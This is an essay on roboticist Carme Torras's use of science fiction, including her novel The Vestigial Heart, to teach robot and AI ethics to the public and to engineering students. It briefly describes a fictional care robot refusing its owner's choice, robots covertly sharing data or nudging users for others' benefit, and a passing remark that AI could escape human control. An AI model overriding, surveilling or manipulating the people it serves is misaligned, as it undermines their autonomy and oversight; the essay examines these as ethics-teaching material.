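# Carme Torras on science fiction as a tool for teaching technology ethics

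## How Carme Torras came to use fiction in the debate on robots

Carme Torras is a roboticist and novelist in Barcelona who argues that science fiction helps people think about how robots and artificial intelligence affect them. She first made the argument with the general public in mind, while researchers were debating whether machines should look after children. She later applied it to university teaching for engineers and computer scientists.

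Torras is a research professor at the Institut de Robòtica i Informàtica Industrial, which the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) and the Technical University of Catalonia (UPC) run jointly. She has held the post since 1991, according to Notícies Dígitals' *Carme Torras i Ramon López de Mántaras adverteixen dels riscos d'una IA* (2026), a report on the honorary doctorate that the Universitat Jaume I gave her that November. Her group works on assistive robots, which help people who cannot manage daily tasks alone. The UPC ethics committee's biography mentions prototypes for dressing, feeding and cognitive training. Her fiction, written in Catalan, includes two prize-winning novels and a story collection, *Estimades màquines* ("Dear Machines"). All three books are about ethical dilemmas that AI and social robotics raise, according to barcelona.cat's *Carme Torras*.

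### Social robots and roboethics

A social robot is a robot with a body and some autonomy that communicates with people to provide a service, for example in care, teaching or shops. Its predecessor, the industrial arm, repeats programmed movements on a production line, often inside a cage. In *Social Robots*, first published in the journal *Mètode* in 2014, Torras (2015) listed what social robots need. People with no training must be able to programme them. The robots must be safe by construction, handle soft objects that change shape, work despite imprecise perception and, above all, learn and adapt to surroundings that nobody specified in advance.

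At the time she was mostly describing a research agenda. In March 2026 Barcelona was installing 600 ARI social robots to reinforce its remote-care service for older and vulnerable people, according to El Debate's *Barcelona despliega robots asistentes para mayores que viven solas* (2026). In December, *Una solución a la soledad*, a report by Romance (2026) for the television channel laSexta, described robots in older people's homes in the city that detect possible falls, remind people to take their medicine and help with their emotional wellbeing.

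Roboethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies the good and bad effects of robots on individuals and society. Its liveliest debates have been about military and medical robots, privacy and legal responsibility. Torras is interested in robots in the home. In *Social Networks and Robot Companions*, Torras (2018) described two cases: an old person with a mild cognitive impairment who believes the robot cares about them and leaves every decision to it, and a child so attached to a robot companion that they do not properly develop empathy.

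Nobody can say with confidence how common such cases will be. In the *Mètode* article, Torras pointed out that people keep finding uses for technology that its makers never planned. Mobile phones, for example, began as a tool for business. Since prediction is so unreliable, she reasoned, it is sensible to imagine several possible futures and debate the pros and cons of each, so as to steer research towards the better ones. Science fiction writers already imagine such futures as part of their work. She cited the Center for Science and the Imagination, which Arizona State University set up in 2012 after the novelist Neal Stephenson complained that scientists had lost the ability to do great things. The university's president had replied that perhaps writers were at fault for no longer giving scientists an ambitious future to build.

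### The novels

Torras also had a more practical reason to try fiction. She had given many talks on social robots to lay audiences, but with little success, because her listeners were not very interested in technology and thought robots were harmless toys. Meanwhile, her research was moving from assembly lines to care. She recalled in an interview with Pou (2024), *Carme Torras*, that she started to think that companies would sell care robots and people would use them. She worked out how she wanted them to be while writing, and she credits this with the design of the social robots her group later built.

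Torras's novel *La mutació sentimental* ("The Sentimental Mutation") won the Manuel de Pedrolo prize for science fiction in 2007 and came out in April 2008. MIT Press published it in English in 2018 as *The Vestigial Heart*. Its heroine, Celia, is thirteen and terminally ill when she goes into cryogenic sleep. About a century later, doctors wake and cure her, and a woman named Lu adopts her. In Lu's world, everyone has a robot assistant, schools teach pupils to use search programs instead of thinking, and companies erase their employees' memories to protect trade secrets. Many human emotions have died out. Celia still has hers, so she fits badly with her new mother and greatly interests Silvana and Leo. Silvana is an "emotional masseuse" who tries to recover the sensations that humans have lost. Leo is a bioengineer designing a creativity prosthesis for Doctor Craft, the owner of the leading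 robot company, CraftER.

The opening chapters of Torras's *La mutació sentimental* (2008) show this world through small domestic scenes. A robot counts Craft's breaths while he sleeps and analyses his urine when he gets up, and Craft thinks he would trust it more than his mother. Lu has to live without her robot for a couple of weeks for the child's sake, and gets stuck at the control panel of her own house. A page of reading instructions addressed to robots precedes these chapters and lists different chapters to load depending on the owner's temperament.

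Torras's English summary of the plot gets the century wrong. In the 2020 Revista IDEES essay *Science fiction favors engaging debate on artificial intelligence and ethics*, Celia comes back to life "in the 21st Century". The Catalan version, Torras and Peralta's *L'interessant debat sobre IA i ètica que propicia la ciència-ficció*, gives the twenty-second century, as does the blurb of the novel's Spanish edition, *La mutación sentimental*. The MIT Press cover of Torras's *The Vestigial Heart* is consistent with this, describing Celia as a girl *from* the twenty-first century. The novel confirms the later date, since Lu has to hunt for clothes in the style of the early twenty-first century so as not to startle Celia.

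The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The Vestigial Heart* found that Torras "is not subtle" and that her characters tend to state the themes outright, but praised her for treating their situations with empathy where others might have written an alarmist tract against science. Such directness is a fault in a novel, though probably less of one in a book that people will use to start a debate.

The book opens with a line from the philosopher Robert C. Solomon's *The Passions* (1977): "It is the relationships that we have constructed which in turn shape us." Solomon meant relationships between people. Torras applies the line to people and robots, which explains her title. If robots help to bring up one generation after another, some human capacities will grow at the expense of others, and thought, feeling and relationships will gradually change. Her characters disagree about whether that is bad.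 One complains that slave robots make their owners despotic, entertaining robots take away their users' brains, and efficient ones spoil people by doing everything for them, even making their decisions. Another answers that a robot can also stimulate people and foster their creativity.

A second novel, *Enxarxats* ("Networked", 2017), moves from robots to social networks. Its subjects, as Torras lists them, include the persuasion techniques of influencers, computer games meant to promote social change, the emotional problems caused by spending too much time with mechanical companions, and a kind of digital immortality in which an avatar is built from everything a person has put online. She added an appendix of links to websites and abstracts.

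### The robot nanny debate

Torras set out her case for fiction in 2010, in a journal debate about childcare robots. The debate was prompted by *The crying shame of robot nannies*, in which Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield looked at machines then in development and asked what would happen if robots took over some or all of the work of a child's main carers. They raised questions about privacy, accountability, restraint and the deception of children, and warned of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child fails to form normal bonds with its carers. Interaction Studies printed widely differing replies alongside the paper in *Volume 11, Issue 2* (2010), including one subtitled "why it is too early to worry". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson agreed with the Sharkeys on many points, but objected in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* that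 exaggerating a threat helps no more than trivialising it.

In *Robbie, the pioneer robot nanny*, Torras (2010) sided with the Sharkeys and asked for a wider audience for the debate. In their closing response, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) wrote that they had wanted to open a conversation among researchers from different disciplines. Torras wanted to extend it beyond the research community. She argued that people will develop any technology they can, so robot nannies are coming, will soon be affordable, and will then do part of the work of bringing up children. In her view, education and feelings are at the core of human nature, so the choice of what kind of robot to build belongs to everyone, and everyone therefore needs the information and motivation to form an opinion.

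The first step in Torras's argument is the weakest. She supports it only with a general appeal to history, and if it were strictly true, there would be little point in asking the public whether robot nannies should exist. It would still make sense to ask which kind people will accept, and she focuses on that question. She wants buyers to be able to tell a robot that brings out a child's best abilities from one that creates dependence, spoils the child or replaces the parents.

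Torras drew on the Sharkeys for information and on three old stories for motivation. The earliest is Isaac Asimov's "Robbie" (1940), about a girl and her robot nursemaid, which Torras cites from the 1950 collection *I, Robot*. The Sharkeys had asked whether a robot should stop a child who is about to run into heavy traffic. In Asimov's story, Robbie saves the girl from being run over while her parents and the other adults stand paralysed. Torras connects the scene with Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot would have to save people even against their will and so limit their freedom. In the *Mètode* article she applied this to children, who may need some exposure to danger to grow up independent.

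In "Robbie", the parents also quarrel over whether the girl would be better off with a dog. The mother prefers the dog and objects to the robot on emotional grounds, while the father is a rational man convinced of the benefits of technology. Torras values the quarrel because it brings out the reasons on both sides. However, a rescue at the end largely settles it in the father's favour, and Torras herself remarks that Asimov saw robots positively. A parents' group that read only this story would therefore be discussing a plot weighted towards the robot.

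In "Nanny" (1955), Philip K. Dick satirised manufacturers who build robot nannies to make their competitors' models obsolete, and then their own, so that families must keep buying. His Nanny has a screen that lets parents watch their children's outdoor adventures from the living room, which is the privacy problem that the Sharkeys raised half a century later. Torras particularly admires how Dick uses pronouns, calling Nanny "it" when the omniscient narrator describes a scene and "she" when the child is watching.

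In Ray Bradbury's "I Sing the Body Electric" (1969), a family has an electrical grandmother, and one child refuses to accept her in place of a dead mother until she proves to be immortal. Torras sees a real advantage in robot nannies because they do not come and go as human ones do and do not lie, so parents know who they are leaving their children with. The claim that they do not lie is hard to reconcile with the Sharkeys' worry about deception, since a machine that acts out affection may mislead a child without saying anything false.

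Bradbury's robot grandmother is also a clear example of the emotional surrogates Torras opposes. These are machines that stand in for a person in a relationship of affection, such as a robot nanny in place of a parent. Torras accepts household robots as appliances, even ones that entertain and mind children, and compares them to televisions, security cameras and games consoles, but she objects when companies sell them as emotional surrogates. She agrees with the Sharkeys that a long-term experiment on children in the care of robots would be unethical, and adds that the same experiment should not be left to the market, where it would take place uncontrolled in the homes of incautious buyers.

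The line is sensible, but her own material suggests that manufacturers cannot draw it alone. She recalls the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that children had to feed and nurse, and to which many became attached in 1997 even though it was a toy. Dick's pronouns illustrate the same problem, because the child will say "she" whatever is printed on the box. Torras seems to have taken this into account in her laboratory. The people for whom her group built a feeding robot insisted on a face and a voice, so, as she explained to Pou, it begins by announcing that it cannot understand speech and is not a living being. In the same interview, she expressed much less worry about a lonely, very old person's fondness for a robot than about a child's. Her basic position had not changed by November 2026, when, according to Notícies Dígitals, she said in her doctoral address that technology does not replace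 human affection but frees time for carers.

None of the three stories is evidence about what robots do to children or helps settle the point on which Bryson and the Sharkeys disagreed, and Torras did not claim otherwise. She wanted the public debate to rest on documented facts, and she used fiction to get people to care about those facts and picture the situations. To describe this role, she borrowed a sentence from a 2007 editorial in *Nature* saying that science fiction does not foretell the future but helps readers understand how it will feel.

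Torras bases her claim that fiction does this better than lectures on her own experience. After the novel came out, she wrote, "my views reached incomparably many more people through fiction than through science". She gives no figures for the novel's readers or the audiences at her talks, and she repeated the remark in *Mètode* without adding any. The remark is plausible, since the novel had won a prize and received press coverage. But it is only a loose comparison of audience sizes, and she offers no evidence on whether any readers came to think differently about robots.

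In 2010, Torras hoped such stories would be discussed in schools, parenting forums, meetings on the future of technology and social gatherings about education. She wanted families to read and argue about them before deciding what to buy. In her view, researchers had a duty to tell others because they were the first to know. She mentioned only in passing that universities had begun to use science fiction alongside scientific and humanistic education, as a sign that the genre could bridge the gap between academics and lay people. She was not yet trying to reach engineering students.

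## Her argument for fiction in engineering and computing degrees

By the late 2010s Torras was addressing a narrower audience, the students who will design robots and AI systems. In articles and talks between 2018 and 2024, she argued, often in almost the same words, for teaching them ethics through fiction. She had already spoken in 2013 at "Robotics meets the Humanities", a public forum at one of the main robotics conferences, and did so again in 2018 at another forum of that name. Engineers shared the stage there with filmmakers, novelists and dancers. *Robotics and AI meet the Humanities* (2019) summarises her talks at both. She wrote that roboticists can combine their physical models with the models of people that psychologists and social scientists build. She added that they can also work with science fiction writers, because roboticists and writers both invent things that do not yet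 exist.

### An experiment without an impact study

Torras starts her argument with a difference between digital technology and earlier machines. Farm machinery and household appliances took over heavy or repetitive work, while robots and AI programs also take part in decisions, feelings and relationships, which people had considered exclusively human. In *Robotic assistants* (2018), a talk at a European Research Council event, she treated these effects as new and distinguished them from problems that robots share with other technologies, such as military use, job losses, legal liability and privacy.

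Her examples in the 2018 *Mètode* article are mostly about software. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and the company removed it within a day because it had picked up racist and sexist remarks. Torras concluded that when programs learn from people, responsibility for how well they work passes from the programmers to the users. This understates Microsoft's responsibility, since the company chose to let strangers train its product in public. She also described a game in which players raced to name the objects in a picture, and their answers led to Google's picture-labelling technology. Sessions averaged 91 minutes, and she asked whether it is ethical to design games or technology to be addictive and then profit from them.

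Nobody can reliably predict what such technology will do to people over decades, and companies release it without waiting to find out. Torras called this "a worldwide experiment without any prior impact study". In a short undated text, *Anticipatory science fiction to foster ethical debates on AI and robotics*, she contrasted it with a past in which people could analyse the social effects of a technology before it spread. The contrast is overstated, since cars and television spread long before anybody understood their social effects, but her argument depends only on poor forecasts and high stakes. In the 2018 *Mètode* article, Torras therefore repeated her earlier advice to imagine possible futures and debate them.

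Engineers can also learn a lot from trials. During the pandemic, Torras's group tested a robot that gives cognitive training to people over seventy with mild impairments. The team feared that the robot would scare them, but the participants wanted more of it, perhaps because they had been confined for months. Torras and Ludescher (2023) describe the trial in *Writing science fiction as an inspiration for AI research and ethics dissemination*, a chapter of Chetouani, Dignum and colleagues' *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2023) based on a tutorial that Torras gave to a European AI school in October 2021. A trial like this can show whether people take to a robot at first, but not whether a child who grows up with one will develop empathy properly, which is one of Torras's main worries. Fiction is most useful for questions like that one.

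In *Ethics of Social Robotics* (2024), a review article, she argued that social robots spread much more slowly than other AI applications because they have bodies and cost more, which gives society more time to agree on ethical principles and teach them. She told Pou in the same year that AI had "got out of hand", whereas "in robotics we still have time". This hardly contradicts what she wrote in 2018, which was mainly about phones, networks and learning programs. But it is inconsistent with her prediction elsewhere in the review that accelerating technology and keen adoption by social institutions "will make everything evolve fast".

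Barcelona's experience in 2026 fits both statements. The 600 robots that El Debate reported in March are very few compared with the number of phones in the city, but a social institution did adopt them, and for a group that Torras worries about. Also, only the hardware has to spread slowly. Once a robot is in someone's home, new conversational software could arrive about as quickly as it does on a phone. So there is probably less time than the pace of installation suggests, though I still expect many of today's students to graduate before social robots are common.

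### Discussion, principles and cases

Torras wants engineering students to have this debate before they start designing. Two professional associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, a body for electrical and electronics engineers, want something similar. The 2013 edition of their model curriculum for computer science includes "Social Issues and Professional Practice" among its 18 knowledge areas. The ACM had formally recognised the need to teach these issues in 1991. Yet in 2019 Torras knew of only a few courses devoted entirely to robot ethics. In 2024 she still found very few, and even fewer on social robots. She often quotes the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz, who wants students to ask whether they should create a technology as well as whether they could. Torras herself once enrolled in mathematics and philosophy at the same time, and she told Pou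 that having to choose was "a trauma".

Torras thinks learning specific content matters less in ethics than in the other subjects of an engineering degree. She wants an ethics course to make students aware of the social consequences of their future jobs and better at analysing and debating them. Since people's values often conflict, she does not want the course to "unify the views of students around a set of rules".

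In the Revista IDEES essay, Torras called legal regulation necessary and education even more important. She also treats some questions as settled. According to the 2024 review, designers must entirely avoid sexist and racist robots, and people who want to deal with a human must be able to. A teacher who follows her therefore has to decide which questions are open to debate.

Philosophers have thought about hard cases for a long time, but Torras finds their texts often too abstract for engineers and computer scientists. She still wants students to know the main theories, and takes a list of seven from the philosopher John Sullins:

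- consequentialism or utilitarianism: bring the greatest benefit to the greatest number of people;
- deontology: act only on maxims that could become universal laws;
- virtue ethics: rely on the moral character of virtuous people;
- social justice: treat everyone equally unless there is a firm justification for doing otherwise;
- common goods: accept the constraints of living in a community;
- religious ethics: follow norms that come from a spiritual authority;
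- information ethics: follow policies and codes for creating, sharing and using information.

Several of these contradict one another, and none is adequate for every case. Torras therefore adopts hybrid ethics, which combines general moral principles with guidelines drawn from particular situations. She takes this approach from *Moral Machines* (2008) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who call reasoning from principles "top-down" and reasoning from particular situations "bottom-up".

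One example is her treatment of robots that simulate emotions. The general principle is that robots should not deceive vulnerable users, because people who have been misled cannot choose rationally. But feigned emotion can sometimes help people. Human carers sometimes feign affection for a patient's good, and in a search-and-rescue experiment that Torras cited in her European Research Council talk, people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it showed fear. She concluded that designers should generally avoid simulated emotions or use them very cautiously, and that users should know they are dealing with a machine.

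The weakness of hybrid ethics is that it does not say what should give way when a principle and a case conflict. Here the cases softened the principle, but another teacher could keep it intact given the same cases. Wallach and Allen were writing about building moral behaviour into machines, either by programming a theory into them or by letting them learn from experience, whereas Torras applies the idea to human students. I think it suits students better, because they already have the judgement that a machine would lack. In 2024 she called the approach the prevalent one in robotics, though she cited no survey.

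### Where the cases come from

Torras draws on Neal Stephenson, the novelist whose complaint led to the Arizona centre, to explain how fiction can supply the particular situations students need to reason from. In his 2011 essay "Innovation Starvation", Stephenson wrote that science fiction can "supply a coherent picture of that innovation being integrated into a society", as well as into an economy and people's lives. He wanted to inspire engineers to build great things again, whereas Torras uses the same quality of fiction to get them to ask what they ought to build. An exercise about a care robot may mention only a patient and a machine, but a novelist can also work out who paid for the robot, what the family did with the time it saved and what happened to the nurse.

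Real incidents such as Tay can also supply situations, with the advantage that they happened, but they involve technology already in use. Fiction can deal with robots that nobody has built. Torras also quotes three American teachers, Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, who found that fiction lets students discuss emotionally charged issues without making the discussion personal. However, the coherence that Stephenson praises can make a guess about society more convincing without making it more likely to be right.

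Torras prefers social science fiction, which amplifies problems that already exist in an early form. When an audience member at the AI school asked whether tales set on distant space stations are harder to use as ethical exercises, she agreed that some have little to do with present problems. Her favourite example is the television series *Black Mirror*, which takes one digital technology per episode to its extreme. In one episode, people rate each other through a phone app, and the ratings determine their social and economic status. She recommends Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* because it raises practical questions about a household robot, such as who may configure it or switch it off and whether anyone has the right to hit it. She sees the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, as a digital version of E. T. A. Hoffmann's tale "The Sandman".

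She especially praises *Robot and Frank* (2012) for its realism and educational value. Frank is a retired jewel thief whose mind is failing. His son buys him a robot carer so he does not have to watch his father all the time. Frank grows increasingly attached to the robot and trusts it more, and the people around him react in different ways. The website Teach with Movies based a robot ethics lesson on the film.

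The film suits her method because one understandable decision by a tired son leads to two risks that the 2024 review lists separately, and students can disagree about whether he was wrong. The risks are that patients become dependent on a robot and that relatives neglect their responsibilities once a robot provides the care. The film is more realistic socially than technically. Frank can hold a conversation with his robot, but in 2024 the feeding robot from Torras's own laboratory had to warn people that it could not understand them.

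Torras also sees particular value in stories by researchers, such as her own novel and those in Illah Nourbakhsh's *Robot Futures*. She argues that they illustrate the issues accurately and appeal to technology students. She told Pou that her scientific knowledge helps her see which futures are feasible. This is a good reason to trust a roboticist on what a robot might do, but less reason to trust one on how a family or an economy would change. Roboticists can also mislead people about robots. Her 2024 review cites Nourbakhsh's criticism that they describe what robots do in loaded terms that make it sound grander than it is. Most of the works she recommends, however, are by professional writers and filmmakers.

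### Fiction as a misleading guide to AI

Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, pointed out that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not foresight or technology assessment. To make the drama work, it often portrays AI as human-like or autonomous. Students who take such a story literally may worry about the wrong things, while those who take it as a metaphor may learn a lot about people but little about the technology they will build.

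Torras's own recommendations show how easily a literal reading can go wrong. In her Catalan essay *Ciència i ficció* ("Science and Fiction"), she describes the film *Ex Machina* as being about the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, reads it as being about suppression and deception in a male-dominated world. Torras also presents Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* as a novel about a robot who becomes aware that she was built to serve, but the character is a genetically engineered human. A class could still use the book to discuss servitude, but using it to discuss robot design would be a mistake.

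Other writers worry about literal readings outside the classroom. Jenn Chubb, drawing on research by the Royal Society and others, wrote in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* that stories can change what people expect of a technology. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026), in *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, argued that engineers have taken inventions such as the mobile phone from science fiction while ignoring its social criticism. They also criticised OpenAI's Sam Altman for treating AI in science fiction as a prediction when authors often use it as a metaphor. Heffernan (2023) argued in *Orga is not Mecha* that literal readings are damaging the world. Torras often mentions the *Star Trek* communicator as a forerunner of the mobile phone, so she partly shares the engineers' habit, but she wants to keep the social criticism too.

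When someone at the AI school asked how to stop fiction from portraying science as evil, she replied that scientists have a duty to correct exaggerated claims about its benefits and dangers. Her example was the idea that machines will become conscious and take over, and she did not expect conscious machines for at least fifty years. This is a poor example, because a machine would not need to be conscious to escape human control.

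Torras could give a better reply for social robots. In her 2024 review, she notes that people tend to respond to a robot as if it had some sort of consciousness, even when they know it is a machine. A story that misrepresents a human-like robot may therefore still show accurately how its owner will feel. This reply works less well for other kinds of AI. In the tutorial, Torras discussed a program that American courts used to estimate whether prisoners would reoffend, and which had learned racial bias from historical data. Such a program has no face or voice and is much harder to build a drama around. Teachers can make up for some of this by choosing stories carefully. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) used interviews, a workshop and an analysis of almost 100 recent works to address the gap between killer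 robots and realistic near-future AI.

### The pull towards dystopia

Even a careful selection includes many gloomy stories. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) warns that apocalyptic tales may undermine public confidence in useful AI. They can also hinder people who campaign about real risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, recalls in Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that every early article about its work on AI risk featured the Terminator.

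At the AI school, somebody asked Torras whether *Black Mirror* makes dystopian futures seem normal instead of making people think. She answered that "dystopias are written by optimists", because their writers believe people can still change course. She added that teachers should reflect on a dystopia with their students rather than leave them alone with it. She accepted that happy utopias attract fewer readers and viewers, and thought nothing could be done about it.

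In 2024 she told Pou that science fiction writers have a responsibility to build more utopias, because people come to believe in dystopias and may end up making them come true. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier answer, since dystopias that work as warnings make bad futures less likely, not more. Both effects may exist, depending on whether readers feel able to change anything, but she offers no evidence about which is stronger. Her advice to reflect on the stories with students makes sense either way, because a teacher can ask what the characters, or the engineers before them, could have done differently.

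Torras contributed to two collective books that suggest what a less gloomy story might offer a class. For one, several writers imagined a fairer society on Mars, and Torras wrote an optimistic story about a robot with built-in values that helps the first settlers. For the other, nine writers pictured Barcelona in 2059 as a city in decay, with a prosperous artificial island, Neo Icària, off its seafront. The company that runs the island guarantees residents free healthcare and a job they like. In return, they accept a new implant every year, which the company uses to monitor their bodies and minds. Some characters sign the contract and others refuse. I would choose the island for teaching, because students could reasonably sign or refuse and would have to explain why.

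## The course built on The Vestigial Heart

Torras turned her novel into a university course when MIT Press published it in English. Marie Lee, an editor at the press, suggested that she organise the ethical issues around situations in the plot. Most of the issues were already in the book, because Torras had written it to work out what might happen once robot assistants were common. The 2018 edition ends with an appendix of 24 questions for reading groups. For teachers, she added 100 slides and a 76-page handbook, *Teacher's Guide to 'Ethics in Social Robotics'*. Instructors can download both for free from the publisher or her website. She designed the course mainly for computing and engineering degrees, but also recommends it for philosophy, psychology, political science, cognitive science and linguistics.

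### Six themes and 24 questions

The course has six themes with four questions each, given here in shortened form.

| Theme | Questions |
|---|---|
| Designing the "perfect" assistant | Should anyone promote public trust in robots, and how? May designers make robots that generate reliance? Should they rule out deception? Could robots be used to control people? |
| Appearance and emotion | How does a robot's appearance affect public acceptance? What are the advantages and dangers of simulated emotions? Have you experienced the "uncanny valley", the revulsion people feel at a machine that looks almost human? Is emotional attachment to robots a good thing to encourage? |
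| The workplace | Will robots mainly create or destroy jobs? How should people and robots share work? Do experiments on people's dealings with robots need special oversight? Must intellectual property law change for joint work by humans and robots? |
| Education | Are there limits to what a robot can teach? Where does help turn into dependency? Who should choose the values that robot teachers pass on? How should robot and human teachers relate to each other? |
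| Human-robot interaction and human dignity | Could robots' decisions undermine freedom and dignity? When, if ever, may robots act as emotional surrogates? Could they be therapists for people with mental disabilities? How far should users be able to adjust robots, or enhance themselves with them? |
| Social responsibility and robot morality | Can anyone guarantee safety and prevent hacking? Who is responsible for what robots do, and should their moral behaviour be adjustable? When does society's wellbeing outweigh the privacy of personal data? What digital divides may robots cause? |

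These questions are of very different kinds. A class can look up evidence on jobs, and students can recall whether a lifelike robot has ever made them uneasy, but no study will settle whether it is right for a robot to stand in for a friend.

Every session follows the same order, which Torras explained in *Assistive Robotics*, a 2019 article in the journal *Dilemata*. Students start with scenes from the novel, then turn to the scholarly background. Next they discuss the four questions, for which the teacher has hints. In every session after the first, they finish by revisiting issues from earlier sessions that the new scenes also illustrate.

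The article reproduces most of the session on human dignity as an example. In the scenes, the bioengineer Leo defends robots that give people new abilities, while Silvana, the emotional masseuse, objects to the personal bond between robots and their owners. On emotional surrogates, Torras contrasts two views. David Levy expects many people to fall in love with robots and considers this normal, while Joanna Bryson thinks robots should be servants that people can switch off at will. In her hint for this question, Torras refines the position she took in the robot nanny debate. She finds it acceptable for an adult in full command of their faculties to choose such a companion, but says designers should generally avoid emotional surrogates for vulnerable users, especially children. On therapy, she repeats a question from Laurel Riek and Don Howard about what happens to patients when the treatment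 ends and the robot goes away.

The background sections also describe experiments. In one, adults played Mastermind cooperatively with a robot and then had to switch it off, which would erase everything it had learned. They hesitated three times as long when the robot had been agreeable and intelligent as when it had been neither. Such findings are useful in a course based on a novel because they show which of its situations have some basis in real human behavior.

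Torras does not always distinguish the novel from evidence. The education session discusses Celia's schoolmate Xis, who panics when she is separated from her robot. Given how the school trains its pupils, Torras finds it unsurprising that Xis shows signs of reactive attachment disorder, the condition that Noel and Amanda Sharkey feared in children raised by robots. Xis can help students picture the Sharkeys' concern, but she is not evidence for it, because Torras invented both her and the school.

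The course leaves out military and surgical robots, legal regulation, and the possibility of robots with consciousness and morality. Torras excludes these subjects because existing courses and books on robot ethics mostly deal with them and neglect the practical concerns of engineers and lay people about robots that will share their everyday lives. She also regards robot consciousness as highly speculative and leaves it to professional philosophers. She recommends other books on military robots, medical robots and the law. The last session still covers legal liability at some length, including a proposal to fit learning robots with a tamper-proof "black box" that records what they learn and from which inputs.

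### A session on the perfect assistant

The opening session begins with Doctor Craft, the owner of the robot company CraftER. He has concluded that nobody can change human nature, so he must keep customers content by choosing the stimuli around them to control what they feel. His robots must therefore get to know their owners quickly. If a robot took a week to work out how to wake its owner or how much sugar to put in his coffee, the idea would fail. But two pages later, while a machine dries and massages him after his bath, Craft himself wants a creativity prosthesis, or an assistant that would warn him when he was thinking along familiar lines and show him more promising ones.

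In another scene, the robot ROBco complains that Leo ignores its alarms, skips maintenance and puts off updates. Torras supposes that Leo is stricter when he designs robots for other people. Leo and Craft want different things as users than they do as makers, so it is hard to define a perfect assistant. Under a code of ethics she cites, robotics engineers should consider their customers' wellbeing and expectations, but this is little help with a customer like Craft, who wants both to be comfortable and to be jolted out of his habits.

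Torras next gives the class some published wish lists. Malcolm Peltu and Yorick Wilks based theirs on the virtues of a Victorian lady's companion. Their ideal assistant recognises its owner's emotions and intentions, behaves predictably, has a model of its own capabilities, and is polite but firm in the owner's interest. None of the virtues Torras picks out involves making the owner think differently, so this assistant would suit Craft's customers better than it would suit Craft. She also summarises seven manufacturing standards from a South Korean robot ethics charter of 2012. They require that a human can always take control and that makers minimise the risk of psychological harm, including addiction. Her link for the charter leads to a WordPress blog, so teachers should check the charter's official status before presenting it as policy.

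Torras then discusses the four questions. On trust, she cites a 2015 European survey in which 64% of respondents had a positive view of robots, down from 70% in 2012, although more of them had personal experience of robots. On reliance, she contrasts the Korean standard with a statement by Nuria Oliver, then a research director at the telecoms company Telefónica, that companies design technology to be addictive because otherwise they would not make money. On deception, designers are supposed to make it obvious that a robot is a machine, but a humanoid body suggests human abilities.

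On the last question, whether robots could be used to control people, Torras starts with surveillance. A robot may pass on personal information without its owner's knowledge. It can also give its owner information that influences his choices, which is how Craft's product is meant to work. Torras wants students to ask who decides which habits a robot encourages and who benefits. A man on a diet might set his robot to distract him between meals, or to remind him how ashamed he will be if he eats. A government could use similar programming to reduce health spending, a company to increase its profits, and a political party to gain support.

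The ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin call this subtle influence "nudging", a term they take from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Torras follows them in distinguishing three degrees of paternalism, or interference with people for their own good:

- weak paternalism: preserve people's wellbeing as they would presumably wish;
- libertarian paternalism: steer people towards more productive behaviour without closing off any choices;
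- strong paternalism: protect people even against their own voluntary choices, through legally imposed safety measures.

Designers also have three options for how much say the user gets:

- opt in: the user selects the preferences;
- opt out: the robot has a default setting that the user can change;
- no way out: the user cannot disable certain alarms or exceed certain limits.

Torras does not match the degrees of paternalism with the options, but a class could try it with Craft's coffee. If he asks his robot to help him cut down on sugar, he has opted in, and the paternalism is weak. If the robot comes with a low-sugar setting that he can change, he can opt out, and the paternalism is libertarian. If it refuses him a third spoonful because the law sets a limit, he cannot opt out, and the paternalism is strong.

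The match no longer holds if the company chooses a default that makes customers buy more coffee. Customers could still opt out, but the default would not be paternalism of any degree, because it would not be for their own good. Torras's question about who benefits therefore separates help from manipulation better than either list does.

She then turns to nudges that benefit other people. Borenstein and Arkin ask whether designers may design robots to nudge their owners to be more ethical. One robot they imagine draws its owner's attention away from work to a child who has been sitting alone in front of the television. Another looks through its owner's schedule and encourages her to spend her free time on an adult literacy campaign. Torras asks whether there would be a moral duty to build robots that enforced social justice if this were feasible and ethically acceptable. Students could reasonably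 answer no, since many acceptable things are not obligatory.

Torras also considers the objection that phones and smartwatches nudge people too. She replies that robots have far more potential to do so, because they can follow their users around and because a physical presence is more persuasive. The point about following is weak, since most people carry their phones with them. The point about presence is stronger, and she cites a study to support it.

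The session ends by returning to Craft. When his robot Alpha+ tries to wake him, he calls it a "confounded beast" and shoves it away, which shows that even a well-meant nudge can go wrong with a bad-tempered user. Torras doubts that people can agree in general terms on what counts as ethical behaviour in a robot. She hopes instead that engineers will find criteria for each case.

In the last session, students learn how Craft dies. Alpha+ refuses to let him try the unapproved creativity device without full medical monitoring, so he switches the robot off, and the device kills him. Under the Korean standard, Alpha+'s makers were right to let him take control, but he might have lived if he had been unable to switch the robot off.

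### The course in use

Zoe Falomir taught the course in English at the University of Bremen in the winter semester of 2018/19 and again in the summer of 2019, each time over about three weeks. According to her course page, *Ethics in Social Robotics Readings*, she kept Torras's six themes and added an introduction on robots, ethics and fiction. Her students read the novel in blocks, from chapters 1 to 5 in Session 1 to chapters 29 to 31 in Session 6.

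Falomir allowed 36 hours for the seminar, 60 for writing an essay and 24 for preparing a talk. Attendance counted for 30% of the grade, the essay for 50% and the talk for 20%. Her timetable has only 24 hours of meetings in the winter and 21 in the summer, so the 36 hours may include some reading.

The essay had to answer one of the seminar's questions, using set readings. The talk was on the same topic and ideally lasted about twenty minutes, with a discussion afterwards. Falomir wanted the talk to explain the facts well enough for classmates to ask interesting questions. Apart from the talk, students earned marks in the seminar only for attending, so the scheme rewards analysis more than debate, although Torras wants students to get better at both.

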